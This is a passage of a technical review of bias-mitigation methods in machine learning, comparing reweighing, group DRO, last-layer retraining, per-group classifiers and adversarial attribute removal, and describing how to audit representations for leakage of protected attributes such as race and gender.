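Reweighing makes the training labels independent of A, but the predictions may still depend on A. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an evaluation of fair classifiers, states the assumption that if the predictions follow the labels closely, and the labels are independent of A in the training data, the predictions are likely to be independent too. But the model will make its predictions for the original, unweighted population. A perfect predictor has zero loss under any weights, so reweighing does not change it, and in the running example its demographic parity gap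 stays at 0.4. At the other extreme, if X contains nothing useful except A, a model trained on the weighted data gives everyone a 40% chance of being positive and the gap disappears. Weights only change how much each error adds to the loss, so they have the least effect when the model makes few errors.

### Balanced subsets and the worst cell

Reweighing equalises the base rates but leaves more negatives than positives. A stricter approach makes all four combinations of A and Y (cells) equally common. Group-balanced subsampling cuts every cell to the size of the smallest. In the running example, this keeps 200 records from each cell and discards 1,200 of the 2,000. Weights can produce the same balance without discarding records.

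Reweighting and subsampling give different results in large neural networks because these networks can fit every training record, which leaves no errors for the weights to act on. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making a network larger raised its error in the worst cell when the data were reweighted but lowered it when they were subsampled. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a large network trained on a balanced subset had an error rate of 15.1% in its worst cell, compared with 25.6% for a smaller model trained with weights. Both had an average error rate of about 11%.

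Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, makes the worst cell the explicit target. It looks for

min over θ, max over (a, y): L_{a,y}(θ),

where L_{a,y} is the average loss in one cell and θ now stands for all the model's weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that keeps a running weight for each cell. At each step it raises the weight of cells with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to them. They call each cell a group, so "worst-group accuracy" in this literature means accuracy in the worst cell.

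Their CelebA task was to tell blond hair from dark, with sex as A. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst cell. Group DRO at first also reached 41.1% in the worst cell, because both models fitted the training data almost perfectly and had almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from memorising rare cases. With this penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% in the worst cell and 93.5% on average, while ordinary training reached 37.8% and 95.8%.

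Fixed weights did almost as well on CelebA, with 83.3% accuracy in the worst cell against 88.9% for group DRO in a wider search of settings. They failed on MultiNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The weighted model reached 64.8% in its worst cell, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. A small cell is not always a hard one, so weights based on size can overemphasise the wrong cell. For convex losses, some set of weights always gives the group DRO solution, but Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for non-convex losses, which are usual in neural networks.

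Some of group DRO's apparent advantage came from weak baselines. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested every method with 50 random settings on four datasets and ran each setting five times. Ordinary training reached 79.7% in the worst cell on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-cell accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for balanced weights, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead over subsampling came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and subsampling trained about seven times faster.

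Idrissi and colleagues chose the best settings for each method by worst-cell accuracy on validation data, so even ordinary training relied on labels for A. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-cell accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that labels for A matter more for choosing a model than for training it. An organisation that can label only a few thousand records would therefore be better off putting them in the validation set.

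### Retraining only the last layer

A labelled validation set can also be used to train part of the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network in the ordinary way, without using A. They then freeze the encoder, discard the classifier, and fit a new logistic regression to Z on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every cell. The new classifier minimises log loss plus a penalty that sets many weights to zero. To use more of the data, they repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

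The method relies on the encoder having learned the useful features even when the original classifier doesn't use them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They trained a network on pictures where every bird had its usual background. It was right only 38.4% of the time on the worst combination of bird type and background in the ordinary test set, but 94% of the time when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions on the ordinary pictures still depended on the background.

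On the blond-hair task, retraining the last layer raised worst-cell accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, about the same as group DRO, and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-cell accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and obtains further gains by retraining on features selected from all layers.

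### Worst-cell accuracy and independence from A

High accuracy in every cell limits one kind of dependence on A, because it brings the model's decisions close to equalized odds. If a model is right at least 88% of the time in each cell, both groups have true positive rates between 88% and 100% and false positive rates between 0% and 12%, so each rate differs by at most 12 points between the groups.

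It puts no comparable limit on the demographic parity gap. The perfect predictor in the running example has 100% accuracy in all four cells and still has a gap of 0.4. It also doesn't limit how much the scores reveal about group membership, because they can identify each person's group even when every decision is correct.

Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, so an attacker with access to Z can recover A exactly as well as before. Subsampling and group DRO retrain the encoder and stop A from being a useful shortcut to Y, but their objectives do not penalize it for encoding A in Z.

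### Penalties that match the groups' distributions

Adding a penalty that measures how differently Z is distributed in the two groups can change the representation without an adversary. The penalty needs to compare more than the averages of Z. If half of one group has Z = −1 and half has Z = 1, while everyone in the other group has Z = 0, both averages are zero but Z identifies the group perfectly.

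The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole distributions by measuring the similarity of pairs. Let z₁, ..., z_n be the representations of one group and z′₁, ..., z′_m those of the other. The penalty is

MMD = (1/n²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(z′_i, z′_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(z_i, z′_j),

where each sum runs over all pairs and k(z, z′) = exp(−γ|z − z′|²) is close to 1 for similar points and close to 0 for distant ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between groups. With γ = 1, the example above gives 0.51 + 1 − 0.74, or 0.77. With enough data and this kind of similarity function, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

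Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, add this penalty to a model that compresses X into Z and reconstructs X from it. The decoder receives A separately, so Z doesn't need to contain A for a good reconstruction. The model also assumes that Z and A are independent before it sees any data. Neither feature is enough if A and Y are correlated, because Z has to keep information about Y, and some information about A comes with it. Training therefore maximises

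F − β MMD,

where F rewards reconstructing X and predicting Y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing every pair in a batch is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the MMD by comparing averages of 500 random features. Their encoder takes A as an input along with X, so this version needs A for each new person.

Like other fixed penalties, the MMD needs no adversary, but its sensitivity depends on γ. If γ is very small, the penalty mostly compares averages, and if γ is very large, it treats any two different points as unrelated. The MMD estimate is also noisy when a batch has few members of one group.

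Matching the overall distributions has the same drawback as an adversary that aims at demographic parity. If Z in the running example were the true label, the MMD would be 0.20 with γ = 1, so the penalty would push the model away from perfect prediction. Penalties on the gap in the groups' predictions are simpler still, but Z can still encode the protected attribute.

### A threshold for each group

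To achieve equal opportunity, the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues only has to set a threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match. Usually no pair of thresholds achieves both, so the method may need to randomize.

Suppose a threshold gives the first group a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The score is less accurate for the second group, whose highest possible true positive rate at the same false positive rate is 60%. To equalize the rates, the decision-maker applies the threshold to a random two-thirds of the first group and accepts a random 20% of the rest. The first group's true positive rate is then (2/3) × 80% + (1/3) × 20%, or 60%, and its false positive rate stays at 20%. The decisions now satisfy equalized odds, but they are less accurate for the first group and no more accurate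 for the second.

The method needs A for each new person, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the standard analysis assumes the true value is known. When A is known and may lawfully be used, the adjustment takes little computation and works without access to the model's training data or internal workings.

### A classifier for each group

Separate classifiers go further than separate thresholds. The groups share an encoder, but each has its own classifier, so a classifier never has to compare people from different groups and cannot use A as a shortcut to Y. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared this design with adversarial training and several other methods. (This is a different team from the one behind *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*.)

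In the first experiment, the researchers used colour as an artificial version of A that they could control. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The researchers turned some of these images grey, so that five classes were 95% colour and five were 95% greyscale. The test set contained every test image in both versions, so a model that used colour as a clue to the class would lose accuracy.

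The skewed data lowered accuracy considerably. An ordinary network trained on them recognised 89.0% of the colour test pictures, while one trained only on greyscale pictures recognised 93.0%.

Each separate classifier was trained only on pictures of its own kind. At test time, Wang, Qinami and colleagues added the two classifiers' scores for each class and chose the class with the highest total, which does not require A. They then repeated the comparison on CelebA, with sex as A and 39 labels such as "smiling", and evaluated 34 of them. The CelebA figures below are mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives, with men and women given equal weight among each label's positives.

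| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 with skewed colour | Mean average precision, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Adversary, encoder trained to make it guess evenly | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Adversary, method of Zhang and colleagues | 84.1% | – |
| Separate classifiers, own group's only | 88.9% | 73.8% |
| Separate classifiers, scores added | 92.0% | 76.3% |

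Using only the classifier for the picture's own group, instead of adding the scores, gave hardly better accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ordinary training. Each classifier had seen just 250 examples of each of five classes, and adding the scores lets the other classifier make up for this.

Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. It also did not fully remove the attribute. A new linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale pictures with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after. Wang, Qinami and colleagues suggest that the encoder needs features that happen to reveal the attribute. When they trained a network only on colour pictures, where colour could not help it, a linear classifier could still tell colour from greyscale with 82% accuracy. They give the example of a loan application that lists the applicant's job as "nurse". The job suggests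 that the applicant is a woman, but the bank also needs it to assess the loan.

According to the paper's abstract, separate classifiers outperform all other methods, but oversampling did better on CelebA, a result reported only in the text. When the second kind of picture came from another image collection instead of being a grey copy, oversampling scored 78.6%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary training and 83.5% for separate classifiers. Oversampling did worse than ordinary training because the network memorised the few pictures repeated in its training data. Separate classifiers helped most when a label was heavily skewed towards one sex. With little skew, the loss of training examples could outweigh the benefit.

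These results are for accuracy on balanced test data. Using separate classifiers does not train the encoder to remove information about A, and may even train it to keep features that help classify only one group.

### Leakage after balancing

Balancing does much worse by the standard of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who test whether an attacker can tell a person's gender from the model's outputs. They call the attacker's accuracy the model leakage, λ_M, with 50% as chance. The dataset leakage, λ_D(a), is an attacker's accuracy on true labels with enough random errors to match a, the model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms). Bias amplification is the difference:

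Δ = λ_M − λ_D(a).

The measured leakage in COCO stayed between 68.5% and 71.0% when the attacker had a different depth or only a quarter of the training data.

Balancing the data by discarding images cut the training set for COCO, which has object labels, from about 22,800 images to about 6,200, and the one for imSitu, which has action labels, from about 24,300 to 14,700. Wang, Zhao and colleagues then trained an adversary on the network's last convolutional layer, with and without balancing the data.

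| | COCO: leakage | COCO: Δ | COCO: F1 | imSitu: leakage | imSitu: Δ | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Balanced data | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Adversary | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 | 62.7% | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 54.9% | 2.5 | 39.0 | 57.5% | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Balancing slightly increased bias amplification, probably because it cannot balance unlabelled content. When the researchers covered every person in COCO with a black box, the attacker still reached 64.0%, and F1 fell to 41.8.

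The adversary cut amplification by 54% in COCO and 68% in imSitu, and lowered F1 by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Leakage above chance fell less, by 27% and 53%, although one passage of the paper describes the larger figures as cuts in leakage. The result is still much better than what Tong and colleagues later achieved on imSitu, where an adversary that read only the output reduced leakage by a sixth to a fifth. The attackers in both studies also read only outputs, so neither study shows how much gender information remained in the representation.

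Balancing works well in one set of experiments and badly in another because the experiments measure different things. Balanced data remove the reward for using A to predict Y, which improves accuracy in the cells where that shortcut fails. But the network can still respond to other features that differ between the groups, and an attacker can detect those responses even when they barely reduce accuracy.

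### Comparisons under equal tuning

Because tuning affects results so much, a comparison is informative only if every method is tuned about equally thoroughly. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned ordinary training and 13 alternatives separately on each of seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. As the baseline, they chose the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy seen in each group. For every other method, they looked first for settings that beat this baseline in both groups, and only then for settings that narrowed the difference between the groups but did worse in one of them.

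As is typical, most methods barely differ from ordinary training in the CelebA results, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and A was sex. Higher scores in the last two columns mean smaller gaps.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worse group | Equalized odds score | Demographic parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| Resampling | 86.4 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 67.4 |
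| Separate classifiers | 86.4 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
| Adversary (LAFTR) | 86.6 | 83.7 | 81.2 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.1 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.6 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 67.3 |
| Penalty on the gap | 85.6 | 83.2 | 93.9 | 75.9 |

The exception is the penalty on the gap between the groups' predictions, which improved the demographic parity score on six of the seven datasets and lowered overall performance on six. Performance fell most on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with age as A, where the demographic parity score rose from 81.5 to 96.7 and AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. Tan and colleagues chose settings in a way that favours accuracy, so the table shows only how far each method can close a gap with little loss of accuracy.

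On the test data, group DRO and separate classifiers each improved performance in both groups on one of the seven datasets, resampling and last-layer retraining each did so on two, and LAFTR did so on three. Only RandAugment, which makes random changes to the training images and doesn't use A, improved both groups on all seven. Tan and colleagues recommend trying such augmentation before any specialised method. But their averages show that it slightly widened the performance gap between the groups on five of the seven datasets, so it is better described as improving performance in both groups than as reducing dependence on A.

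Several methods looked misleadingly good on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining raised the equalized odds score there from 66.5 to 97.8 but did little on the datasets with real protected attributes. Tan and colleagues warn that a background is easier to separate from a bird than sex or age from a face. Much of the evidence for group DRO and last-layer retraining comes from datasets like Waterbirds, although the blond-hair task is an exception. Waterbirds understated how well separate classifiers work, since they reached only 74.6% accuracy there, against 85.6% for ordinary training. The smallest combination of bird type and background has only 56 training pictures, so one of the classifiers had very few examples of one type of bird.

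*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight mitigation methods on tables of personal records and found that all of them narrowed gaps by lowering the privileged group's rates of positive decisions and raising the other group's. Depending on the method, the privileged group's true positive rate fell by a large amount in 25% to 63% of tasks. In contrast, earlier work on images and text had more often found that both groups lost accuracy.

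Adjusting decisions after training is no more dependable. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared a threshold optimiser with a method that seeks equalized odds while keeping the scores calibrated, meaning they match the actual frequency of positives. Neither was consistently robust, and each did better on different datasets, so results on a public benchmark are a poor guide to which one an organisation should use on its own data.

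## What a fresh classifier recovers after adversarial training

Most of these comparisons measure task accuracy and gaps in decisions, which are weak evidence about whether A is still in the representation Z. Even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training, an attacker can often still recover A by training a new classifier on the same Z after the encoder is fixed.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

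The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier keeps up with an encoder that is still changing. Suppose that Z is a single number, +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The adversary learns that a positive number means the first group. The encoder can then swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong, and swap them back once the adversary has caught up. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, even though Z always identifies the group perfectly. An attacker trained on any one version of this encoder is right every time.

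Real encoders don't swap signs so neatly, but the usual objective does reward them for misleading the adversary. Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues (2026), in *CutClean*, a method for removing private attributes from image networks, point out that an adversary's loss is highest when it is confidently wrong. An adversary can be reliably wrong about A only if Z reveals A. They therefore train the encoder to reduce the mutual information between A and the adversary's guess, Â:

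I(Â; A) = Σ P(Â = j, A = k) log₂ [P(Â = j, A = k) / (P(Â = j) P(A = k))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of j and k. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that is always wrong produces only two of the four pairs, each with probability 1/2. Each pair contributes 1/2 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or half a bit. The total is 1 bit, the same as for an adversary that is always right, so the encoder gains nothing by reversing the guesses. This corrects the objective, but it still measures only what one particular adversary has found.

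That adversary may also be too weak. It is usually a small network, it gets only a few updates for each change in the encoder, and it stops training when the main model does. An attacker can choose any type of classifier and train it on a fixed Z until its accuracy stops rising.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

The standard demonstration comes from Elazar and Goldberg. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and updates a running summary. Z was the final summary, a vector of 300 numbers. The attacker and the adversary had the same architecture, a single hidden layer of 300 units, so the attacker had no advantage in size.

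The main model predicted either the sentiment of a tweet or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg inferred the sentiment from emojis, then deleted the emojis and, for the mention task, the user names. For race they had 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the author's location and the words in the tweet. For gender and age (under 35 or not) they had about as many tweets, but from only 436 people, whose LinkedIn profiles supplied the labels. They again used balanced labels, so chance accuracy was 50%.

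| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy ended within one point of 50% in three of the four rows, and within four points for race in the mention task. The attacker was clearly more accurate than the adversary in every row. Adversarial training removed about three-fifths of the attacker's advantage over chance for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender.

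Even these figures may understate the leakage, because the attackers trained on the same tweets the encoder had learned to remove A from. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker in the sentiment task recovered race with 59.7% accuracy, up from 56.0%.

The encoder did not remove A even from its own training tweets, so overfitting does not explain its failure on new ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on nine-tenths of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining tenth. These attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, whereas they should have scored about 50% if the encoder had removed A from those tweets.

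Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random starts to find out what the attackers were using, and picked out the tweets whose race label at least nine of the ten attackers got right. Many of these tweets contain spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", which are informative but not the most obvious markers of dialect. Their words were also rarer in the training data than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly, perhaps because rare words appeared too seldom for the encoder to unlearn them. But most of the leakage came from the way the LSTM combined the words, rather than from the vectors for individual words. The attacker reached 67.8% when the word vectors of a well-protected encoder were combined with the LSTM of an unprotected one, and 59.3% with the opposite combination.

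### Stronger adversaries

In case the adversary was too weak, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger hidden layers, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once, each with its own random initialization. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for selected settings.

| Adversary used in training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
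| 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| λ = 5 | main task failed | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Only the group of five adversaries substantially reduced leakage for all three attributes, but task accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower than with a single adversary. The other changes had no consistent effect. With 8,000 units, the adversary was effective against gender leakage, but age leaked slightly more than with no adversary. Each setting has only one figure, so some of these differences may be noise.

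Making the adversary too strong can also keep the model from learning the main task. With five adversaries, main-task performance stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model never learned the task. Results were even more erratic when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. The attacker then reached 73.5% with no adversary, 60.6% with the standard one, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five. Every larger adversary and every other value of λ that still allowed the model to learn the main task left more leakage than the standard setting.

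Magliolo and colleagues also found that giving the privacy term too much weight can make the attribute easier to predict, even with their corrected objective. On Waterbirds, where the attribute is the background, the accuracy of their last adversary fell from 91.5% to 69.2% as they raised the weight from 0 to 1, then rose to 83.6% at a weight of 1,000. These scores come from classifiers trained alongside the encoder, so a fresh classifier might have recovered more.

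### New authors and new kinds of text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, object that an attacker in the original experiments can exploit any correlation between Z and A, even one peculiar to a single set of tweets. Some clues to gender, such as the phrase "as a mother", work almost anywhere. Other words may point to one age group in reviews of accessories and a different one in reviews of films, and some correlations are accidents of a finite sample. Barrett and colleagues argue that if the attackers rely on clues that don't carry over, the leakage would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

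They repeated the experiments on gender and age in the mention task, but set aside 10,000 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They also applied the attackers, without retraining them, to several other collections.

| Test data | Age: no adversary | Age: adversary | Gender: no adversary | Gender: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
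| 100 newly labelled Twitter authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the original collection, most of the attackers perform at or near chance, which seriously weakens the claim that these encoders leak gender and age in general. Twenty-eight volunteers also had trouble with tweets whose authors' gender the attackers had predicted correctly and confidently. Their ratings of how male or female each author seemed did not differ significantly between men's and women's tweets.

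However, the reply does not show that the leakage was an illusion. After adversarial training, attackers still scored 53% to 54% on new authors from the same collection, and ten attackers trained on different random halves of the data gave very similar results. The age attacker also reached 55.1% on blogs, where the age attacker for the unprotected encoder had scored at chance. Barrett and colleagues' claim that the leakage fails to generalise even to a new sample from the same domain therefore seems too strong.

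The new collections also can't show that adversarial training worked, since the attackers on the unprotected encoder failed there too. The failures show only that those particular attackers didn't carry over to new data. The experiments don't test how well a new attacker would do if someone trained it on the encoder's output for labelled blogs. Applying an old attacker to new data is the right test if the worry is that a classifier trained on the original data will use A elsewhere. If the worry is that the recipient of Z will try to infer A, the attacker should be trained on labelled examples from the recipient's own domain.

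The reply also leaves out race, which had leaked most. Race was the attribute Elazar and Goldberg had themselves tested on unseen tweets, where the attacker's accuracy rose. Since the race labels were partly based on the words in each tweet, some of what the attacker recovered may be better described as dialect, but dialect is still a proxy for race that the adversary was supposed to remove. Barrett and colleagues accept that adversarial training does not always remove bias, and describe their contribution as methodological.

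### Attributes the model was never asked to learn

A model trained to detect sentiment can encode race even when the two are uncorrelated in its training data. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same effect in models for faces, scenes, text and medical records, and called it overlearning. One of their networks learned to tell men from women in photographs of faces, using data in which race and gender were almost unrelated. An attacker could still recover race from its representation with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

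The result hardly changed when all the training faces were of people of one race. Attackers still recovered race from the representations of more varied test faces with 61% to 62% accuracy. Adversarial training could not have prevented this, because an adversary has nothing to learn when A is the same for everyone in the training data. Song and Shmatikov suggest that complex data lead a network to learn general-purpose features, especially in its early layers, and that some tasks may be impossible to learn without features that also reveal other attributes. For example, there may be no features that predict a person's gender accurately without also revealing their race.

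When race did vary in the training data, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy from 62% to 53% and barely affected the main task. Greater adversarial pressure made the attribute easier to recover on the faces and on a set of restaurant reviews. Song and Shmatikov suspect that the adversary had come to dominate training. They also recovered considerably more than an earlier study of adversarial removal had reported. That study's attacker was a logistic regression, which is weaker than the network it had trained as the adversary.

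Magliolo and colleagues found more recent evidence of overlearning. They balanced a set of celebrity photographs so that gender and hair colour were unrelated, then trained a network on them to recognise blond hair. A linear classifier could still predict gender from the network's last block with 88% accuracy.

### Voices, gene activity and hospital notes

Recent studies in other fields also find that removal is incomplete, and several show the drawbacks of attempting it. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied voice representations, which a system compares to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They used recordings from 11,209 people, with different speakers in the training and test data, and trained against three adversaries at once, for gender, age and accent. They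 then trained fresh linear and nonlinear attackers. When the representations had been trained without an adversary, these attackers predicted the gender of test speakers with 90% and 91% accuracy, respectively.

| λ | AUROC for recognising the same speaker | Gender, linear attacker | Gender, nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 85.4% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 67.5% | 70.0% |

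The AUROC was 0.83 at λ = 0.2, so the system had lost much of its usefulness by λ = 5. (The paper also gives gender results for λ = 0.2 and 0.5, but they are identical to the validation and test scores of the model without an adversary, which looks like a copying error.) Removing gender unsurprisingly makes the system less useful, because pitch helps to tell speakers apart and also to tell men from women.

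It is hard to say how much gender information remained at λ = 5, because 80% of the speakers are men. Guessing "man" at random 80% of the time, without using the recordings, would be right for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the speakers. An attacker that is right about 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women has almost the same accuracy but has recovered a good deal of gender information. The figures for age and accent are even less informative, since all of them are below the accuracy of always naming the largest group. An attacker's success can only give a lower bound on leakage, although Olijslager and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds.

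In a repeat of the experiment on a second dataset with 1,024 speakers, the linear attacker's accuracy for gender fell from 62% to 53% as λ rose from 0.2 to 5, while the AUROC for recognising speakers fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The nonlinear attacker scored exactly 53.43% at every value of λ, with no variation between random starts. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer would produce this pattern, so the attacker had probably learned nothing, and its low score is not evidence that gender information was removed.

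In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity while trying to remove information about sex, tissue, and the equipment and study each sample came from. To make the adversary strong, they used a deep network and updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's loss rose during training and then levelled off, which suggested that the removal had worked. But a plain logistic regression trained afterwards could still recover the attributes better than an identical one trained on shuffled labels.

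This result rules out the simplest explanation for leakage, that the attacker was more powerful than the adversary, because the attacker here was much simpler. Paul and colleagues suggest instead that the adversary may still have been too limited, or that the attributes may be correlated with age. Recovery mostly declined as they strengthened the adversarial term, though not steadily. Differences in prediction error between tissues shrank at first but could then grow again, which they attribute to the loss of useful biological signal.

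Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) come closest to complete removal in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They adapted a language model with eight billion parameters to summarise hospital stays. The model computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, and a hospital might store the last vector for searching or monitoring. The adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race from this vector. The test data had equal numbers from five racial groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

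| Training | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial pressure, 2,000 steps | 23.0% | 21.9% | 14.9 |
| λ = 0.02, 1,200 steps | 20.3% | 20.6% | 14.5 |
| λ = 0.02, 2,000 steps | 22.7% | 22.8% | 14.3 |
| λ = 0.5, 2,000 steps | 22.8% | 22.5% | 7.2 |

ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches the one a doctor wrote. After 1,200 steps with a small λ, both attackers were near chance and the summaries were almost as good as before. Another 800 steps undid the gain. With λ = 0.5, ROUGE-L halved, and race was still about as easy to recover as it had been without an adversary. The result at 1,200 steps is less impressive than it looks, because attackers given the unprotected vector had scored only three points above chance.

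The method also succeeded only on that one vector. When Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the tokens instead, another common way to represent a document, a linear attacker recovered race from the same protected model with about 32% accuracy. They then trained the model against a nonlinear adversary that used the average directly, but the lowest accuracy they achieved was still 31%. Race could also be recovered from the finished summaries with 30% accuracy, about the same as from summaries that doctors had written.

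### Auditing a representation

These disputes suggest how to test a claim that an encoder has removed A. The auditor first freezes the encoder and saves exactly the vectors that other people or programs will receive. Removing A from a different layer, or from a different summary of the same layer, doesn't show that these vectors are free of it. If training produced several versions of the encoder, as with the 1,200-step and 2,000-step models above, the version to test has to be chosen using validation data, to keep the test data untouched.

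The auditor then divides people, rather than records, into three sets for training, tuning and finally testing the attackers. None of these people should have appeared in the encoder's training data. If the same person's tweets or recordings are in both the training and test sets, an attacker can score well by recognising that person, so Barrett and colleagues were right to separate the sets by author.

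Several kinds of attacker are necessary, because no single kind is always the strongest. A reasonable minimum is a linear classifier, a network with the adversary's architecture and a larger network, each tuned on the validation set. The most successful attacker's result matters, not the average. Each attacker should also be run on the representation of an encoder trained without an adversary, where A is known to be present. An attacker that can't find A there is broken or badly tuned, so its failure on the protected encoder is not evidence that A has been removed.

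The auditor also needs to define chance performance. When groups differ in size, the auditor can balance the test set or report balanced accuracy. Training the same attackers on shuffled labels, as Paul and colleagues did, shows what score to expect when the representation carries no information about the attribute. An attacker that scores reliably below chance also indicates leakage, since anyone could reverse its guesses. If the aim is equalized odds, the auditor should also test the attackers separately within each outcome class.

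For new domains, the audit should include both tests from the dispute over tweets. Applying the existing attackers to the new data shows whether the clues they learned still predict A, and training new attackers on that data shows whether A can be recovered at all.

Adversarial training is so unstable that one run provides little evidence about the method. In one of the experiments by Magliolo and colleagues, the adversary's accuracy at the chosen setting was 62%, plus or minus 15 points between runs. To test a claim about a training method, the auditor should therefore retrain the encoder as well as the attackers from several random starts. Retraining only the attackers is enough if the claim is about one finished encoder.

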